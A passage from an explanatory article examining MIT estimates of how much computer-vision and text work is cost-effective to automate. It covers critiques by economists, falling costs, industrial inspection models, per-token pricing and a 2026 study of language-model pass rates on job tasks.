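TIME raised a similar objection when the paper came out. Teaching a vision system to tell medicine bottles apart may take a large collection of labelled photographs, but a language model may need only written instructions. OpenAI had found that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, could moderate online content when given a detailed policy document and a few labelled examples. Thompson agreed that language models might be easier to customise, which could speed up adoption, but said that "costs are still restrictive" as long as a small engineering team has to fit the system into a company's work.

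The bare-bones version, which is close to the case Thompson described, only partly supports this reply. A small team is still too expensive for a bakery with five bakers. But with a small team and free data, the vision tasks worth automating account for 49% of the pay for all vision tasks, more than twice the headline figure.

Svanberg and colleagues give two reasons why firms would still need to customise foundation models. First, their cost estimates already assume that the firm starts from a foundation model, and much of the data for specialised work is private. One manufacturer in the case studies wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no outside developer was likely to have enough pictures of them. This is a good reason to expect some customisation, though it doesn't show how much. Second, progress in foundation models may slow because training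 costs rise so quickly. This second reason depends on the forecast in the 2020 paper about computing limits.

Economists have mostly argued about how to use the 23% figure. In *Rethinking AI's impact*, MIT CSAIL's own announcement of the paper, Antonin Bergeaud of HEC Paris praised it for estimating costs instead of assuming that firms will automate whatever they can. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, used the figure to forecast economic growth. He took an estimate that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, multiplied it by 23%, and concluded that AI would affect about 4.6% of the economy within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this calculation keeps GPT-4-era estimates fixed for a decade.

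Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, make the same criticism and add that the 23% covers only vision, while other kinds of AI have improved faster. They call both "major shortcomings" of the figure. The first, though, is a problem with using the figure as a ten-year forecast.

Aghion and Bunel then replace the 23% with figures based on the paper's simulations of falling costs. They estimate that about 50% of exposed tasks will be worth automating within ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if costs halve every year. In their main estimate, which uses the 50%, AI adds 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Using 23% in the same formula would give about 0.31 points.

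However, Aghion and Bunel apply the 22% yearly fall in the price of computing to the whole cost of a system. In the bakery example, computing is such a small part of the system's cost that a 22% fall in the price of computing would leave the break-even point at about 150 bakers.

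## How costs and adoption have moved since the 23% estimate

In the 2024 paper's most optimistic projection, the cost of a vision system halves every year from 2022, which would make half of vision work worth automating by 2026. Engineers and data make up most of that cost, so chip prices are weak evidence of whether it has fallen that fast.

### What the costs had to do

The bakery example shows how demanding the condition is. This is what the same system would cost in 2026 at each of the three rates in the simulation, leaving out data:

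| Yearly fall in cost since 2022 | Engineering over five years | Bakers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.87 million | about 151 |
| 10% | $1.88 million | about 99 |
| 20% | $1.18 million | about 62 |
| 50% | $179,000 | about 10 |

In the last row, building the system and maintaining it for five years costs less than 11 months' pay for one of the client's own engineers. The bakery with five bakers would not buy it even at that price.

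No one seems to have published year-by-year costs for whole vision systems. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that computing costs would fall 22% a year. They expected data and engineering costs to fall too, but less predictably. For instance, firms might already have collected and labelled the pictures for another purpose, and better software tools might allow smaller teams. They also argued that the component whose cost falls slowest would determine how fast the total falls, because components that get cheaper quickly soon make up little of it.

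The group's own update, by Li and colleagues, used wages from 2024 and new training experiments, but it took the costs of engineers, data and computing from the 2024 paper, so it provides no new evidence on those costs. AI coding tools should have made engineering cheaper, though perhaps by less than one would expect. In their October 2026 interview, *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026), Thompson and Lorica discussed why more AI-generated code has not led to more software releases.

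Engineering costs in the bare-bones version of the model are about a quarter of those in the full project. If the typical project had shrunk from the full version to the bare-bones one between 2022 and 2026, engineering costs would have fallen by about 29% a year. That is well short of halving each year, yet the bare-bones version makes 49% of vision pay worth automating because it also assumes free data. So about half of vision work could be worth automating in 2026 even though the forecast's condition wasn't met. Whether it is depends on how often firms can use an existing vision model largely unchanged.

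### General models on the factory floor

Svanberg and colleagues expected specialised models to remain in use because of private data and slowing progress in foundation models. They mentioned new tools that adapt a vision model through prompts instead of training, but did not know how well these worked in industry.

Industrial inspection is a good place to check because "inspect items for damage or defects" is one of the activities on their list. Much of the recent research starts from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. An engineer can describe a normal part and a faulty one in words, and the system measures which description fits the photograph better. Researchers call this zero-shot inspection when the system has had no training examples of the product. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review, explains that this is attractive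 because new products and new defects often appear before a factory has a full set of training pictures. But the review warns against treating precise defect location as a solved problem.

*GenAU* (2026) is more positive about location, reporting that CLIP-based methods find and locate anomalies well but are weak at explaining what is wrong. Models that hold a conversation about a picture can describe a defect but don't naturally mark the exact pixels. The system in *GenAU* does both, with some loss in detection performance, but its developers had to train it to do so.

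The scores can be low even after such training. *Zero-Shot Learning in Industrial Scenarios* (2026) introduces a collection of more than 80,000 industrial samples in 18 subcategories, along with a method designed for them. The method reaches an average precision of 42.2% in the zero-shot test. Average precision measures how well a system finds defects without raising false alarms, and a perfect system would score 100%. This differs from the share of items judged correctly, so the score can't be compared directly with the 92% accuracy that the average vision task requires, but few factories would replace their inspectors with a system that scored 42.2%.

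*A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) gives some reasons for such results. Many vision-language models shrink a picture to 336 by 336 pixels or less before they analyse it. An inspection photograph of 640 by 640 pixels loses almost three quarters of its pixels that way, and a fine scratch may vanish. General models also write fluent reports with wrong maintenance codes or references to procedures that don't exist, and they have never seen the list of defects that one factory cares about. Developers can change how much a model shrinks pictures, but the unfamiliar list of defects is harder to get around. That problem is close to the argument Svanberg and colleagues made about the manufacturer with its own catalogue of parts.

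For product inspection, the forecast that specialised models would survive looks right so far. Of its two reasons, the first, that general models lack knowledge of the product, matters more than the second, a slowdown in those models. Inspection may also be unusually hard. Many of the 420 vision tasks don't require outlining a tiny flaw. One is checking that trays contain the required items, which a general model might manage much sooner.

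Li and colleagues don't test this possibility. They fine-tuned an image network with at most 88 million parameters, pretrained on 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. That is very small for a foundation model by 2026 standards. They chose it because most industrial tasks are simple, and they say in a footnote that excessively large models "would trivially achieve full automation" of reasonably complex tasks in their setting. If a firm can rent such a model instead of building one, this footnote may matter more than the headline estimate.

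### AI sold by the token

Renting is now the normal way to use a large model. The provider charges by the token, a small unit of text or image data, so the customer pays for use rather than development. Thompson wrote in November 2026 that such a model is "far cheaper to start using than a custom vision system", which lowers the fixed-cost barrier. The shift to renting goes somewhat beyond the forecast in the 2024 paper that AI-as-a-service would spread slowly.

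The change could make automation worthwhile for the car rental office, where scratch checks cost $37,500 in wages over five years and a custom system cost $1 million. If a general model is good enough and costs one cent per photograph (an invented price), with ten photographs per car, the office would pay $600 a year, or $3,000 over five years. If an employee still spends one of the original three minutes taking the pictures and looking at the result, that adds $12,500. The office would then save money if everything else, such as connecting the model to its booking software and dealing with customers who dispute a scratch, cost less than $22,000 over the five years.

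That would buy about six weeks of an engineer's time. Automation, which was hopeless for the office before, is now possible, but only if the office can buy something nearly ready to use. A chain with 500 offices would have $11 million to spend and could probably solve the problem once for all of them. This may be why Thompson still told Lorica, a month before the *Fortune* article, that the fixed costs of implementation favour larger firms. MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms’ automation efforts worth the investment* makes the same point about the group's latest work, that even cheap machines are worthwhile only if the firm does the task often enough to spread the fixed costs.

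Li and colleagues also distinguish between general and specialised services. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell language models at a known price per use, but services built for the tasks of one industry are "generally not yet available". If they are right, specialised vision services have spread slowly, roughly as the 2024 paper forecast. The paper did not account for the possibility that a general service might do some of the same work.

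### Why 11% and 23% measure different things

The 2026 model treats a vision task as a series of decisions. Inspecting a light truck, for example, takes about 20 decisions, such as whether the oil level is adequate, and each has two possible answers. Identifying an animal may take a single decision with hundreds of possible answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimate the number of decisions and possible answers for every task, and five researchers checked the estimates. GPT-4o also estimated how much of each task is visual, since a driver may listen to the engine as well as look at it.

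The AI system reduces the uncertainty about the answer, and a person deals with what remains. Li and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which for equally likely answers is the natural logarithm of their number. They assume that human working time is proportional to the uncertainty the person has to remove:

share of labour saved = (*U*<sub>start</sub> − *U*<sub>AI</sub>) / (*U*<sub>start</sub> − *U*<sub>required</sub>)

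*U*<sub>start</sub> is the uncertainty before any work is done, *U*<sub>AI</sub> is what remains after the AI system has done its work, and *U*<sub>required</sub> is the most the employer will accept. Suppose a biologist has to pick the right species out of 500, and an AI system narrows them down to five. The uncertainty falls from ln 500, or 6.2, to ln 5, or 1.6. If the biologist has to be certain, the system has saved 74% of the work.

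The firm then picks the accuracy at which labour and AI together cost least. Better systems save more labour, but each improvement costs more than the last. In the experiments, a modest system saved 80% of the labour on a task with two possible answers, and one with four times the data and 20 times the parameters saved 91%. On a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase in data and parameters raised the saving from 35% to 75%.

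The assumption about working time is the weak point, because it comes mainly from psychology experiments on how quickly people react when they have more options. The real saving could be well below 74%, since a biologist with a shortlist of five still has to open the picture, study the animal and notice if the right species is not on the list.

In the model, if each firm builds its own system, automation can cost-effectively save 10.8% of the pay for visual work, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. This figure includes only the labour saved on the visual part of a task, whereas the 23% included all the pay for a task once an AI system could do the whole of it more cheaply.

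Allowing partial automation should by itself usually raise the estimate. If two tasks have equal pay, and one is worth automating completely but the other only by 30%, the 2024 method would give 50%, while a method that counts labour saved would give 65%. Since the estimate fell by more than half, other changes must have pulled it down. One may be the standard of accuracy. The 2024 paper used the worst error rate an employer would accept, whereas the late 2023 survey behind the 2026 model asked for the typical error rate of people doing the task, which is presumably lower. Another may be the number of decisions in a task, because more decisions require greater accuracy in each. For a truck inspection to be entirely right 92% of the time, each of 20 independent checks has to be right 99.6% of the time. It is unclear which change mattered most.

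The assumption about sharing matters far more than any of this. The 10.8% rises to 96.7% if all the firms in an industry group share one system per task, and to 99.6% if the whole economy does. These are upper limits, because the cost equation doesn't separately count the cost of installing the shared system at each customer. Even at the upper limit, the savings come to less than 4% of all US pay, because so little work is visual.

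This range is hard to use in a larger calculation that needs a single number, such as Acemoglu's in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. With the new figures, Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy would become 2.2% if each firm builds its own system and 19% if industries share them. Neither result properly corrects the estimate, because the new figures already measure labour saved and Acemoglu accounts for the saving per task separately. But they show that critics had reason to object to a fixed 23%, and that the choice between custom and shared systems could matter more than a decade of falling costs.

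The count of about 1,000 vision tasks in Thompson's 2026 article doesn't match the new paper, in which Li and colleagues surveyed 461 tasks and analysed the same 420 as the 2024 paper, in 263 occupations. Fortune (2024) had already reported the larger count in January 2024, along with an estimate that only 3% of the tasks could be automated cost-effectively at the time, a share that might reach 40% by 2030 if data became cheaper. The count may come from the early draft of the 2024 paper that Svanberg published in 2023. The 3% figure doesn't contradict the 23% estimate, because it is a share of tasks rather than wages.

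### Firms that use AI and tasks that AI does

Surveys of AI adoption usually count firms, which makes them hard to compare with any of these estimates. In the 2026 model, more than 99.99% of firms automate no vision work when each has to build its own system. The few that do are so large that they account for the whole 10.8%. A survey that counted firms would therefore find almost no adoption even if the model were right.

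Svanberg and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McElheran and others, which found that fewer than 6% of US firms used AI-related technologies, but that these firms had 18% of all employees. This fits the prediction that large firms will adopt AI first. The study can't confirm the 23% estimate, though, because it covers all kinds of AI and doesn't measure how much work AI took over.

A firm can also adopt image recognition without automating anything. A shop that installs a camera to count its visitors, which no employee did before, would still report using the technology in a survey. This is probably common. According to a 2018 survey that Svanberg and colleagues cite, 98% of AI start-ups build products that enhance their customers' capabilities, while only half help customers reduce labour costs.

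Radiology shows the difference within a single occupation. When the 2024 paper came out, AI systems could already outperform people at reading some scans. But a hospital that buys one saves no reading time if its radiologists still examine every image. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Agarwal and others gave radiologists an AI system's predictions. The predictions made diagnoses more accurate only when the radiologists could combine them with what else they knew about the patient.

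In later work, Agarwal and others found that it is better to let the AI system decide the cases it is confident about and send the uncertain ones to people. People who see the system's answer tend to give it too little weight and make less effort when it looks confident. That is a problem for the 2026 model, in which the system narrows down the answer and a person completes the job without difficulty. A hospital might save more by dividing the scans between the system and its radiologists, but it would then have to trust the system with some patients whom no radiologist checks.

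*AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, a paper from Thompson's group by Lashkari, Li and colleagues, projects that computer vision automation will reach 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, by 2035. The 23% in the 2024 paper was a share of wages, so the two figures are unrelated. The projection is also hard to reconcile with the earlier papers. It relies on falling computing prices and treats training as the fixed cost, while in the 2024 model computing costs almost nothing and engineers cost millions. Cheaper computing should not bring automation to nearly a quarter of firms if the 2024 paper is right about engineers, so if the new projection is right, the high engineering cost that kept the 2024 estimate down was probably not typical.

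### The study of text tasks

Svanberg and colleagues expected language models to need less fine-tuning than vision models, but left measuring the difference to future work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), from the same group, have since collected evidence on this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from the O\*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time and wrote realistic examples of each. They then had more than 40 models do the examples and asked people with experience of the job to grade the results from 1 to 9. A grade of 7 or more meant that the work was at least minimally sufficient for a manager to accept without edits.

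The study now covers more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 evaluations. About 60% of answers passed across all models, and Thompson puts the rate for the most capable models at about two thirds. Legal work had the lowest pass rate, at 50%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69% (counting only the text-based parts of those jobs). The prompt contained all the information the model needed, which made the test easier than real work, but models also had to answer in 700 words or fewer and could not open files or ask questions, which made it harder.

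When AI passes two thirds of the time, a firm saves less than two thirds of the labour, because somebody has to find the answers that failed. Suppose a task takes an hour, and a person checks every answer and redoes the failures from scratch. If a check takes 10 minutes, the average task needs 30 minutes of human time, half as much as before. If a check takes 40 minutes, the firm saves nothing. Thompson likewise counts review as part of the real cost of AI, and says that going from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step. For text, the fixed cost that dominated the 2024 model has shrunk, and the cost of review, which grows with every task, has taken its place.

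Mertens and colleagues also found that longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. When a task takes a person ten times as long, the pass rate falls from 60% to about 53%. It would fall to about 34% if the slope were as steep as the one METR, an AI evaluation group, found for research and software tasks. Thompson compares AI to a rising tide because of this flatter slope. Each new generation of models gets somewhat better at nearly everything, instead of suddenly mastering one kind of work. The slopes may differ because software has to work to pass, while a manager may accept a memo that is only mediocre.

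In the March 2026 version of their study, Mertens and colleagues projected pass rates of 80% to 95% on most text tasks by 2029, and in a later version, 88% to 97% by 2030. For work as good as an average employee's, they expect pass rates of 85% to 96% by 2030 and nearly perfect results by 2035. These figures extend a trend in which the failure rate halves about every two and a half years. At that pace, the failure rate on a typical task would fall from 43% in mid-2024 to about 9% by early 2030.

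This forecast will be easier to check than the one about vision, because it has a date, a threshold and a method that others can repeat. It still assumes that AI progress continues at its recent pace, and it covers what models can do rather than what firms will pay for. Mertens and colleagues regard it as a fast scenario. They expect slower progress partly because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power, an argument Thompson and his co-authors made in 2020.
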